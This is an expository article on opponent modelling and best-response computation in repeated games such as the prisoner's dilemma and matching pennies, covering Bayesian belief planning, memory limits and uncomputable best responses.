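# Opponent modelling and policy optimisation against adaptive opponents in repeated games

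## What does it mean to play against an opponent that adapts?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice round after round, and each can react to what the others did before. For example, two petrol stations on one road might post their prices every morning, or two countries might decide each year whether to keep to a fishing quota. Opponent modelling means estimating how another player behaves from the record of past play. Policy optimisation means searching for the strategy that earns an agent the most against that player. If the other player ignored the agent, the agent could choose each action for that round alone. But if the other player reacts, a price cut that raises profit today can start a price war tomorrow, so the agent has to consider both what each action earns now and what it leads to later.

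*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses "opponent" for any other agent, whether its interests conflict with the first agent's or partly coincide with them.

### Stage games, histories and policies

The game that the players repeat is called the stage game. The players choose their actions simultaneously, and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff. The best-known stage game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version below, each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

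| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns one more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defect, they earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who first tested it as a repeated game in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

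In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The agent wins if the sides match, and the opponent wins if they differ.

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Agent shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, since both players can do well or badly together.

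A history is the record of both players' actions so far. A policy is a complete rule for playing, which Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) define in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* as a function that takes a history of any length and returns a probability for each action. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so there are 4¹⁰, or just over a million, possible histories of ten rounds. A policy covers all of them, including those that will never occur. The policies that people can write down ignore most of the detail in these histories.

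Comparing policies requires a single number to summarise each stream of payoffs r₁, r₂, r₃, …. This can be the long-run average payoff per round or the discounted payoff, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rounds count for less. The discounted payoff is also the expected total payoff of a game that continues after each round with probability γ, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to an expected length of ten rounds. The long-run average is unaffected by losses that occur only a finite number of times, while the discounted payoff gives the opening rounds the most weight.

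Some situations also have a state that play can alter, such as the stock left in a fishery. In a Markov game, the current state and the players' joint action determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A repeated game is a Markov game with one state, and a Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov game with one player. When no player in a repeated game looks back further than M rounds, Liu and colleagues instead treat the last M rounds as the state. With M = 1, the prisoner's dilemma has four states, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

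### Three policies that look alike until someone defects

Always-cooperate is the policy its name describes. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round one and afterwards copies whatever the other player did in the round before. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and from then on defects for ever. Suppose an agent cooperates in every round except the third:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Agent's total |
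|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | C | C | D | C | C | C | |
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | 19 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | 16 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | 10 |

The opponent's actions in the bottom row change after round three, but its policy stays the same. Grim trigger is one fixed rule, and it prescribes defection for exactly this history. A change in actions is therefore no evidence of a change in policy until one has looked at what came before each action. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues draw tit-for-tat as a machine with two internal states, and the other player's actions switch it between them. They count it as stationary because its rules don't depend on time.

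A policy has changed if it gives different action probabilities after the same history. Within one run of a repeated game, however, no full history occurs twice, because each round makes it longer. An observer can therefore claim that an opponent has switched policies only by assuming that some part of the history, such as the last round, is all that matters to the opponent, and treating situations that share that part as the same.

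### Best responses, and what equilibrium play is good for

A best response is a policy that earns the most possible against a given opponent policy. The best response to always-cooperate is to defect every round, which earns 4 each time. Against grim trigger, a patient agent should never defect. Cooperating forever has a discounted payoff of 3/(1 − γ), while defecting from the start earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted payoff of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is better when γ is above 1/3. Tit-for-tat happens to have the same threshold with these payoffs, although against it the agent can also alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Below the threshold, the best response to either policy is to defect every round.

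The two policies differ in how much the agent loses by a mistake. If it defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation, it earns 4 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, a loss of 2. If it defects once against grim trigger, it loses at least 2 in every later round.

No policy is a best response to all of these opponents, and tournament results support this. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two contests between programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both. In the closest replication, one of a series of tournaments held in 2004 and 2005, it came fourteenth of fifty. The winner, Adaptive Pavlov, played tit-for-tat for six rounds to identify its opponent's type, then switched to a policy chosen for that type. Because tit-for-tat never defects first, this method could not distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a retaliator that had not been provoked.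 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the win to the designer's correct guess that few unconditional cooperators would enter.

Game theorists usually handle an unknown opponent with the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. In matching pennies, it is for both to show heads with probability one half.

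In a finite two-player zero-sum game, an agent can guarantee itself a certain expected payoff however its opponent adapts. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in every round of matching pennies, winning 1 if the pennies match and losing 1 if they don't. If the opponent shows heads with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is 2q − 1 when its coin lands heads and 1 − 2q when it lands tails. These average to zero for any q, so the opponent cannot push the agent's expected payoff below zero, even if it has studied every earlier round. The agent cannot guarantee itself more than zero, because the opponent can also toss a fair coin. Zero is therefore the value of this game. In every finite two-player zero-sum game, the value is both the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee itself and the lowest to which the other player can limit it.

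Tossing a coin guarantees an average payoff of zero against every opponent, so the agent gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes. If the opponent shows heads 60 per cent of the time, an agent that always shows heads earns an average of 0.2 a round, or 200 over a thousand rounds, while the coin-tossing agent still averages zero.

The guarantee is also lost outside zero-sum games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose length both players know, both defect in the last round because no later rounds remain in which cooperation could be rewarded. Since defection in the last round is certain, the same reasoning applies to the ninth round, and so on back to the first. Liu and colleagues cite the general result that if the stage game has a single equilibrium, playing it in every round is the only equilibrium of the finitely repeated game that remains an equilibrium after every possible history.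 An agent that follows this equilibrium against tit-for-tat defects in every round and earns 4 + 9 × 1 = 13, while an agent that cooperates nine times and defects in the tenth round earns 9 × 3 + 4 = 31.

When the game has no known end, there are too many equilibria to choose from. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, and so are two who play tit-for-tat, if they are patient enough. By the folk theorem, there are also equilibria with any frequency of mutual cooperation in between. An agent chooses only its own strategy, and its opponent may be following a different equilibrium. If the agent always defects against an opponent playing tit-for-tat, both average 1 a round when both could have had 3. The agent can guarantee itself a minimum, here 1 a round by always defecting, but it might have earned far more against this particular opponent.

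### Kinds of opponent, roughly from easy to hard

An opponent is stationary if it keeps one policy throughout, and adaptive if its later behaviour depends on what the agent did earlier. These properties are independent. Tit-for-tat, for example, has both because its fixed policy is to copy the agent's previous move.

The easiest opponent is stationary and ignores history, like always-cooperate or the player who shows heads 60 per cent of the time. The agent needs only the frequencies of the opponent's actions, and its best response is to repeat a single action.

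An agent facing a stationary opponent with limited memory, such as tit-for-tat, needs to plan, because the agent's current action determines the opponent's next one. But the same few situations recur, so the agent can learn from them. Work on episodic Markov games applies a similar idea to policies instead of single actions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines an opponent with memory m by a fixed map from the learner's m most recent policies to the opponent's policy. If the learner keeps the same policy for m episodes, the opponent's policy stops changing.

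An opponent that remembers only recent rounds can still be influenced by the distant past. For example, a player can carry out grim trigger by looking only at the last round: cooperate if both sides cooperated, otherwise defect. After the agent's first defection, the opponent defects in each round because it defected in the one before, so an event in round 3 still determines its action in round 3,000. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) rejects a sliding window as a definition of bounded memory for this reason, since an opponent can use its own actions as reminders. Liu and colleagues also reject it, and they require that the influence of older rounds fade exponentially and that action probabilities not swing all the way between zero and one. A little noise can make the influence of the past fade. If the one-round version of grim trigger cooperates by accident with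 probability ε, an agent that keeps cooperating gets back to mutual cooperation after about 1/ε rounds.

An oblivious opponent may change its behaviour over time in any way, but not in response to the agent. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives the weather as an example and contrasts it with other traders in a stock market, who adapt. What the agent has learned about an oblivious opponent may stop being useful, but its actions have no consequences beyond the current round, and in that respect such an opponent is easier to face than tit-for-tat. How difficult it is overall depends on the game. In a plain repeated game, standard algorithms do almost as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. In Markov games, *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves that if an oblivious opponent can vary freely between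 episodes, any learner may need a number of episodes exponential in the episode length.

Adaptive opponents with unlimited memory can defeat every learner. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) prove this in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* with an opponent that responds only to the learner's first action. If the learner opens with one particular action, it suffers the maximum loss in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. The learner cannot know in advance which action to avoid, and its later actions do not affect its loss. With two actions, the learner must open with one of them at least half the time, and the opponent can choose to penalise that one.

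This proves that no method works against everyone, but it gives little indication of how often an agent will meet such a player. Arora, Dinitz and their co-authors argue that a real opponent more plausibly seeks its own gain than the learner's harm. Nguyen-Tang and Arora identify three conditions that together make learning feasible: the opponent has bounded memory, its response rule does not change, and it responds similarly to similar policies (consistency). Under these conditions, their algorithms' average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

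The last kind of opponent also learns, revising its policy in response to play, often to earn more against the agent. In fictitious play, a simple case, a player counts the other's past actions and picks the best reply to those frequencies. In matching pennies, a fictitious player who wants the coins to differ shows tails whenever the agent has shown heads more often. An agent that knows this can show tails too and win. Doing so evens out the counts, so the agent can exploit the opponent this way only every second round. If the opponent breaks ties at random, the agent averages one half per round in a game whose value is zero. An agent can thus earn more against a learning opponent than against an equilibrium player, provided that it knows how the opponent learns.

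A learning rule is itself a fixed function from histories to actions, so under the broadest definition of a policy, even a learner never changes its policy. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues separate the learning rule from the policy by describing an opponent with a function that maps its observations to a policy, which then picks the actions. They distinguish opponents whose policy never changes, those whose policy changes by less than some small amount from one round to the next, and those whose policy may change abruptly. Recent observations of a slow learner are still roughly accurate, but after an abrupt change, earlier observations can be worse than none because the agent keeps relying on them.

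## Why can the best response not be computed by exact dynamic programming?

Exact dynamic programming can compute the best response when the agent knows its opponent's policy and that policy distinguishes only a limited number of situations. The agent then faces a planning problem with one decision-maker, which dynamic programming solves by calculating the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. Every step of this calculation uses the opponent's policy, so an agent that does not know the policy cannot carry it out.

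### When the agent knows the policy

In state s, the agent takes action a and the opponent takes action o. The rules of the game fix the payoff r(s, a, o) and the probability T(s′ | s, a, o) that the next state is s′. The opponent's policy π fixes the probability π(o | s) of each opponent action. By averaging over o, the agent obtains two functions that depend only on the state and its own action:

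R(s, a) = Σₒ π(o | s) r(s, a, o)

P(s′ | s, a) = Σₒ π(o | s) T(s′ | s, a, o)

These are the reward and transition functions of an MDP. The opponent has become part of the environment, like a die whose odds depend on the state. Let V(s) be the highest expected discounted payoff the agent can earn from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

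The opponent's policy π appears in both the reward function R and the transition function P of the induced MDP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that an optimal policy for this MDP is exactly a best response to π.

In a repeated game, the state is whatever part of the history the opponent reacts to. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove that if the opponent looks back K rounds, the agent has a best response that also looks back K rounds and never randomises. Against several opponents, the agent needs to look back as far as the one with the longest memory. An agent that knows its opponents' strategies therefore gains nothing from a longer memory than theirs.

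Tit-for-tat makes the smallest interesting example. Its next action is always the agent's last one, so there are two states: C, in which the opponent is about to cooperate, and D, in which it is about to defect. With the payoffs used so far, the Bellman equation becomes

V(C) = max { 3 + γV(C), 4 + γV(D) }

V(D) = max { 0 + γV(C), 1 + γV(D) }

where the first entry in each pair is for cooperating and the second for defecting. To solve the equations, the agent can set both values to zero, compute the right-hand sides, put the results back in and repeat. With γ = 0.9 this gives:

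| Sweep | V(C) | V(D) | Better action in both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Defect |
| 2 | 6.6 | 3.6 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 8.94 | 5.94 | Cooperate |
| Limit | 30 | 27 | Cooperate |

The values after n sweeps are the most the agent can earn with n rounds left. In the last round it should defect, and in any earlier round it should cooperate, even if tit-for-tat is about to punish it. Each sweep removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the limit. The limit agrees with a direct comparison of plans: always cooperating earns 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 4/(1 − 0.81), or about 21.1, and always defecting earns 4 + 9 = 13.

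With these payoffs, defecting gains the agent 1 immediately, whatever the opponent is doing. It also lowers the agent's payoff in the next round by 3, whatever the agent does then, because the opponent's cooperation is always worth 3 more to the agent than its defection. So the agent should cooperate when 3γ is at least 1, which is the threshold of 1/3 given earlier.

The shortcut depends on the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán works the same example with a payoff of 5 instead of 4 for defecting against a cooperator, and this produces a different kind of best response. Always defecting stops being better than cooperating once γ reaches 1/2, but alternating remains better than cooperating until γ reaches 2/3. At γ = 0.6, alternating earns 7.81, cooperating 7.5 and defecting 6.5.

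A best response can also leave the agent with less than its opponent. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Wang and Lin, 2019) uses long-run average payoffs, again with 5 for defecting against a cooperator. One opponent in the paper cooperates with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 after only the agent defected, 0.2 after only the opponent defected, and 0.1 after mutual defection. The best response is to always cooperate, which earns the agent 2 a round and the opponent 3.67. If the agent always defected, it would hold the opponent to 0.83 but earn only 1.67.

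Training methods rely on the same reduction. In policy-space response oracles, each player builds a collection of policies by repeatedly adding a best response to a fixed mixture of the others' policies. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes this step as absorbing the opponents into the environment and solving the resulting MDP, usually by approximate learning because real games have too many states to solve exactly.

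### Opponents that are hard to answer even when known

Tit-for-tat is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. In *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, Gilboa (1988) studied how the work of finding a best response to known automata grows with their size and number. If the number of players is fixed, the agent can find a best response in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the number of players can grow as well, the problem becomes difficult because the agent has to track the combination of all its opponents' internal states. Eight opponents with ten states each have a hundred million possible combinations.

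Limiting the agent's own memory can make a best response even harder to compute. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, report a result by Papadimitriou for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agent, too, must be an automaton of limited size. Checking whether a given automaton is a best response is efficient only if the agent may use at least as many states as the opponent has. With fewer states, the agent has to treat alike some situations that the opponent treats differently, and the difficulty lies in choosing which ones.

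An opponent with unlimited memory can make the best response uncomputable. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) proves that in almost every game, some opponent that is itself a computer program has a best response that no program can compute, when the agent maximises its long-run average payoff. The exceptions are games like rock-paper-scissors, in which the agent's best reply to each opponent action always earns the same amount. Roughly, the opponent treats some of the agent's actions as answers to questions about other programs, such as whether program number n outputs zero or something else. It simulates those programs a little further as the game goes on and punishes the agent when a simulation exposes a wrong answer. An agent that always avoided punishment would have solved a problem that no algorithm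 can solve.

Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, established a similar result for discounted payoffs, but discounting lets the agent approximate the best response. In the prisoner's dilemma above, everything after round T contributes at most γᵀ × 4/(1 − γ), so the agent can look a limited distance ahead and ignore the rest. To come within 0.1 of the best response at γ = 0.9, it must look 57 rounds ahead. Even against a deterministic opponent, that means comparing 2⁵⁷ sequences of its own actions, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. For long-run averages, even this approximation can fail. Dargaj and Simonsen cite a proof by Fortnow and Whang that some quick-running program for the prisoner's dilemma has no computable response that is even approximately best.

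An agent is unlikely to meet such a program by accident. Most opponents worth modelling react to far less of the history, and the usual obstacle to computing a best response to them is that the agent doesn't know their policy.

### Planning with a belief about the opponent

Without π, the agent still has the payoff table and the rules of the game, but it cannot compute R and P because both average over probabilities it does not have. It therefore cannot evaluate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for any action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the calculation depended on whether the opponent would answer a defection by cooperating or by defecting, which the agent doesn't know.

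The standard repair is Bayesian. The agent lists the policies its opponent might have and gives each a probability b(π). After seeing the opponent play o in state s, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(π) = b(π) π(o | s) / b̄(o | s), where b̄(o | s) = Σ b(π) π(o | s), summed over all the policies on the list

The belief now becomes part of the state. In a repeated game, where the actions settle the next state, the new Bellman equation is

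V(s, b) = maxₐ Σₒ b̄(o | s) [ r(s, a, o) + γ V(s′, b′) ]

The agent can evaluate every term in it, because the unknown π has given way to a belief that the agent itself holds.

Researchers arrived at this construction through two models, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and the Bayes-adaptive MDP. In a POMDP, part of the state is hidden, here the identity of the opponent's policy, and the agent plans with its belief about that part. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent does not know the reward and transition functions and treats its probabilities over them as a state. Garrido-Merchán shows that the two models are the same when the list of possibilities is finite. He also identifies them with a device that the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967 for games in which players don't know each other's aims. In this device, chance draws each player's type before the game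 begins. Some games have other hidden parts. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) point out in *AlphaExploitem* that in poker, fixing the opponent's policy still leaves the agent with a POMDP because it cannot see the opponent's cards.

A belief over two policies is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the opponent plays always-cooperate with probability p and grim trigger otherwise, and γ = 0.9. An agent that cooperates throughout earns 30 against either policy. An agent that defects throughout earns 40 against always-cooperate and 13 against grim trigger, so it averages 13 + 27p. Defecting throughout is therefore better than cooperating throughout only if p exceeds 17/27, or about 0.63. Cooperating while waiting for more evidence doesn't help, because an agent that only cooperates, like Adaptive Pavlov in its opening rounds, cannot tell the two policies apart.

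In this example the agent learns the opponent's type by defecting, but the knowledge changes nothing, since defecting again is now best against either type. That changes if the alternative to always-cooperate is tit-for-tat. Let p be 0.3. The agent can defect in round one and cooperate in round two, while the opponent's action in round two shows which policy it has. From round three on, the agent defects for ever against always-cooperate and cooperates for ever with tit-for-tat:

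- Against always-cooperate it earns 4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 40 = 39.1.
- Against tit-for-tat it earns 4 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 28.3.

The average is 31.5, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. Testing gives the higher average whenever p exceeds about 0.16. The agent needs no separate exploration rule, because V(s, b) already includes the value of the information.

Merging the candidates into a single average opponent would avoid the need for a belief, but it would also remove the fixed type that a test could reveal. In the same example, the average opponent would respond to each defection by cooperating with probability 0.3, independently each time. A defection would then gain 1 but lose an expected 0.9 × 0.7 × 3 = 1.89, so the agent would cooperate throughout and earn only 30. Zhu and Lin prove that merging can change the agent's payoff when the game has several states or the candidates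 have memory. They also prove that merging doesn't change the payoff in a repeated game with memoryless candidates, but only for agents that also ignore the history. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies is equally likely to be one that always shows heads or one that always shows tails. An agent that remembers round one wins every later round, but memory doesn't help against the merged opponent, which chooses heads or tails at random each round.

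Belief-state planning thus needs memory that an ordinary best response does not. Zhu and Lin show that the best response to an opponent drawn at random from a list may require unlimited memory, even if every policy on the list has a short memory, because any past round may hold evidence about which policy the opponent is using. An agent that can't remember enough has to compromise. Wang and Lin found cases in which the best one-round-memory policy against several opponents has to randomise, which is never necessary against one known opponent of that kind.

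### Too many possible opponents

The examples worked because the list had two entries. A deterministic policy with a memory of m rounds prescribes one of two actions for each of the 4ᵐ possible records of those rounds. Leaving opening moves aside, there are 2 to the power 4ᵐ such policies:

| Rounds remembered | Situations | Deterministic policies | Possible states of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
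| 1 | 4 | 16 | 81 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 43 million |
| 3 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.4 × 10³⁰ |

The last column assumes that the agent starts with equal probabilities for all the policies, so it doesn't have to store a probability for each. For every situation, it only needs to record whether it has seen the opponent's response and, if so, what the response was, which makes three possibilities per situation. Identifying a memory-three policy takes just 64 observations, provided that the agent can bring about all 64 situations. Planning takes much more computation than learning here, because the agent needs a value for every state of knowledge it might reach in order to decide in advance which situations are worth bringing about.

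*A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2011) shows how much computation and memory plain enumeration can require. The tournament included every deterministic policy that remembers the other player's last three moves but none of its own. With opening moves included, there are 32,768 of these policies, and pairing them all took about 537 million matches. Adding a fourth remembered move would have required more than an exabyte of memory.

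If the opponent may randomise, there is a continuum of policies it could be following. The usual solution is to count what the opponent did in each situation and include the counts in the state. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) does this with the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which work like running tallies. An opponent with a one-round memory requires eight counts, one for cooperation and one for defection in each of four situations. Eight counts that add up to 100 have about 26 billion possible combinations, though actual play cannot reach all of them.

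The problem remains in general however the list is organised. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) studies an opponent that draws its automaton from a distribution the agent knows. It shows that neither finding a best response nor checking whether a proposed automaton is one can be done in polynomial time. Both become polynomial if the agent knows in advance a limit on the number of automata in the distribution.

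This exception follows from the number of combinations the agent must track. With N deterministic candidates of k states each, the agent must know, for each candidate, whether play has refuted it and, if not, which state it would be in. That gives (k + 1)ᴺ combinations, or 36 for two five-state candidates and about 60 million for ten. The total is polynomial in k for a fixed N, but it grows exponentially with N. Ben-Porath's exception also covers an agent that knows only a maximum size for the opponent's automaton. The computation can then be polynomial but still infeasible, since a fixed list may be as long as the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ policies in the table.

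Even with a short list of candidate opponents, exact dynamic programming may fail if the candidates randomise. A single unexpected action rules out a deterministic candidate. But an opponent that cooperates 60 per cent of the time can produce any sequence of actions that one cooperating 50 per cent of the time can, so the belief may keep taking new values for ever. Zhu and Lin prove that responding optimally to a random draw from finite-memory policies is as hard as solving a contextual MDP, in which chance picks one MDP from a known set and the agent never observes which. No algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon POMDP exactly, and the common conjecture is that contextual MDPs are not much easier. Zhu and Lin therefore suggest that mixing over just a few policies is probably enough to make the exact best response uncomputable.

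This last step rests on a conjecture and applies only to exact solutions. An agent that discounts the future can stop planning after a certain number of rounds and accept a small error. *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents* (2013) derives the exact solution, then gives an approximation that runs in polynomial time. Most practical methods also approximate.

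### A missing model and an outdated one

Belief-state planning assumes that the opponent's true policy is on the agent's list of candidates and that the opponent does not change policy. Garrido-Merchán judges that modelling opponents as finite machines "degrades gracefully" when the list omits the true policy, but catastrophically when the opponents are learning. The claim of graceful degradation is too optimistic for games in which mistakes cannot be undone.

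The earlier agent, which gave always-cooperate a probability of 0.3 and tit-for-tat 0.7, does badly if the opponent is really playing grim trigger. The agent defects in round one as a test, cooperates in round two, sees the opponent defect and concludes that it is facing tit-for-tat. It cooperates in round three, expecting cooperation, but the opponent defects again, which neither policy on the agent's list could have produced. The agent can now do no better than defect for ever. Its total is 4 + 0 + 0 + 0.729 × 10 = 11.3, whereas cooperating from the start would have earned 30.

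Still, if the opponent is stationary, more observation can eventually supply a missing model, since every round is further evidence about the same policy. When the opponent changes its policy, a correct model becomes wrong. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that an agent's expected payoff can then change even though its own policy has not. An agent cooperating with tit-for-tat can expect 30 from any round onwards. If the opponent switches to always defecting, the same behaviour earns 0, and the most the agent can get is 10. The R and P in the agent's Bellman equation still describe the opponent's old policy, and if the opponent keeps changing, the correct solution keeps changing while the agent is still computing the old one.

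Collecting more data does not solve this problem. Suppose an opponent cooperates 90 per cent of the time for 500 rounds and 10 per cent of the time for the next 100. An agent that averages over the whole record will estimate a cooperation rate of 77 per cent. Using only recent rounds would correct the error, but it would discard useful evidence if the opponent had not changed.

In principle the agent can enlarge its state again to account for changes in the opponent. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024) treats an opponent that switches among a known list of policies. After each observation, the agent updates its belief about which policy the opponent is using, then adjusts that belief for the chance that the opponent has since switched. With two policies and a 5 per cent chance of switching each round, this adjustment lowers a belief of 99 per cent to 94 per cent.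 Similarly, an agent that knew how its opponent learned could include the learner's internal state, such as the action counts of a fictitious player. Both approaches require a model of how the opponent changes, and there is less evidence for this than for how it plays. If an opponent switches policy once in 500 rounds, the agent observes only one switch in 500 observations of play.

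## What limits what an agent can find out about its opponent by playing?

An agent sees only how its opponent responds to the actions the agent actually takes. To find out how the opponent responds to defection, it has to defect and accept the consequences. Even a stationary opponent can therefore stay partly unknown, because there may be too many actions to try or because trying one may ruin every later round. If the opponent is also learning, the two players are trying to predict each other.

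### An opponent with a password

Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (1994), describe an opponent for the prisoner's dilemma that defects until the agent has played a secret sequence of moves, such as C, D, C, C, D. From then on it cooperates for as long as the agent defects. If the agent cooperates again, the opponent goes back to waiting for the sequence. With the payoffs used so far, the best response is to play the sequence and then defect for ever, which earns 4 a round. Until the agent has played the sequence, it can earn at most 1 a round.

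This opponent needs only n internal states to track the agent's progress through a sequence of n − 1 moves. But there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sequences, and the agent sees only defection until it plays the right one. An agent that doesn't randomise will therefore open with the same moves whichever sequence is correct. When n is at least 3, its first 2ⁿ⁻¹ moves are too few to contain every sequence, so some opponent of this kind holds it to a payoff of 1 a round throughout those moves. With 21 states, that is more than a million rounds. Randomising doesn't help much, since for some sequence the agent has at most an even chance of success in the first half of those rounds.

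How much the delay matters depends on how the agent weighs later payoffs. A search of any finite length has no effect on the long-run average, so Fortnow and Whang also count the rounds a policy needs before its average comes close to its final level. With discounting, the agent may do better not to search at all. At γ = 0.99, earning 4 instead of 1 from round 1,000 onwards is worth about 0.013 in round one, while cooperating once in round one lowers the agent's payoff by 1. An agent that plans with a belief about the opponent could reasonably leave a long password undiscovered for ever.

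A self-interested player would have little reason to behave like this. Once the agent has found the sequence, the opponent cooperates while the agent defects forever, so it earns 0 a round when it could earn 1 by defecting. A more plausible player might respond to the password with mutual cooperation, perhaps to recognise its allies. An agent that didn't know the password would then face the same search for a payoff of 3 a round instead of 4.

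A secret sequence does not stop the agent from winning in matching pennies. If an opponent shows tails until it sees the sequence, the agent can ignore the sequence, show tails too and win every round. The agent can win 1 whether the opponent shows heads or tails, so the opponent cannot reward or punish it, and the agent only needs to predict the next move. Fortnow and Whang prove that, after a polynomial number of rounds, an agent can win every round against any deterministic finite automaton.

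In their method, the agent first plays a fixed test sequence and treats the opponent's responses as a label for the state the opponent has reached. For each label, the agent keeps a list of moves that have won from there, and it adds one move whenever the label comes up again. If a listed move loses, two states must share the label, so the agent lengthens the test sequence to tell them apart. An automaton with n states has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states, which limits how often this can happen. Once a winning list is long enough, it contains a cycle that the agent can repeat forever. If the agent doesn't know n, it starts by assuming 2 and doubles the number whenever it meets a contradiction.

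A loss in matching pennies shows the agent that two states it had confused are different, and there are few such pairs. In the password game, a failed attempt rules out only one of 2ⁿ⁻¹ sequences.

The result covers only deterministic automata. Fortnow and Whang also give a randomising automaton for matching pennies that has no best response. An agent that shows tails k times and then heads forever has an expected average of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so it always does better by switching one round later, but an agent that never switches averages −1. The lack of a best response matters little in practice, because the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes.

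### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Fortnow and Whang call a policy, such as grim trigger, vengeful if it may punish the agent for ever for something the agent did early in the game. No learner can be optimal against all vengeful opponents because, as in Arora, Dekel and Tewari's proof, it cannot know which opening move the opponent will punish.

Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet had avoided this problem in 1989 by considering only automata that the agent can bring from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. This condition admits tit-for-tat but rules out grim trigger. They proved that a single program can learn to play optimally against every opponent that meets the condition.

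Fortnow and Whang keep the vengeful opponents and lower the standard instead. They allow the agent a grace period of finitely many rounds, then compare it only with policies that would have made the same moves during that period. An agent that always defects against grim trigger earns 1 a round when it could have earned 3, but it still meets the standard because no policy earns more after the first defection. One program eventually plays optimally in this weaker sense against every deterministic finite automaton, although it may need exponentially many rounds against the password opponents.

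The proof of this result shows how much the agent can lose during the grace period without violating the guarantee. The agent first tries to steer its opponent into a group of states that the opponent can never leave and in which every mistake can be repaired. It starts learning only after that. Grim trigger has just one such state, in which it defects for ever, so the method would provoke the punishment on purpose and still count as a success. For an agent that discounts the future, the losses during the grace period may be most of what it stood to lose.

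Against some opponents, even a grace period is not enough. One of Fortnow and Whang's programs for the prisoner's dilemma gives the agent a reward that grows the longer the agent waits to claim it, and gives nothing until then. Whenever the agent claims the reward, it would have done better to wait longer, but if it never claims the reward, it gets nothing.

### Best responses that no program can carry out

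Vicki Knoblauch gave the first example of an uncomputable best response, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Nachbar and Zame followed with a result for discounted payoffs. Fortnow and Whang's construction for long-run average payoffs shows how large the loss can be.

Their opponent plays in phases, each twice as long as the one before. For each phase, it picks one earlier round and one program from a list of all programs, then checks whether that program, after a set number of steps, outputs the move the agent made in that round. If it does, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates. An agent that is itself a program is on the list, so the opponent repeatedly matches it and defects. Each punishment phase is about as long as all earlier play. Even if the agent had earned 4 in every earlier round, a phase at 1 a round would pull its average down to about 2.5.

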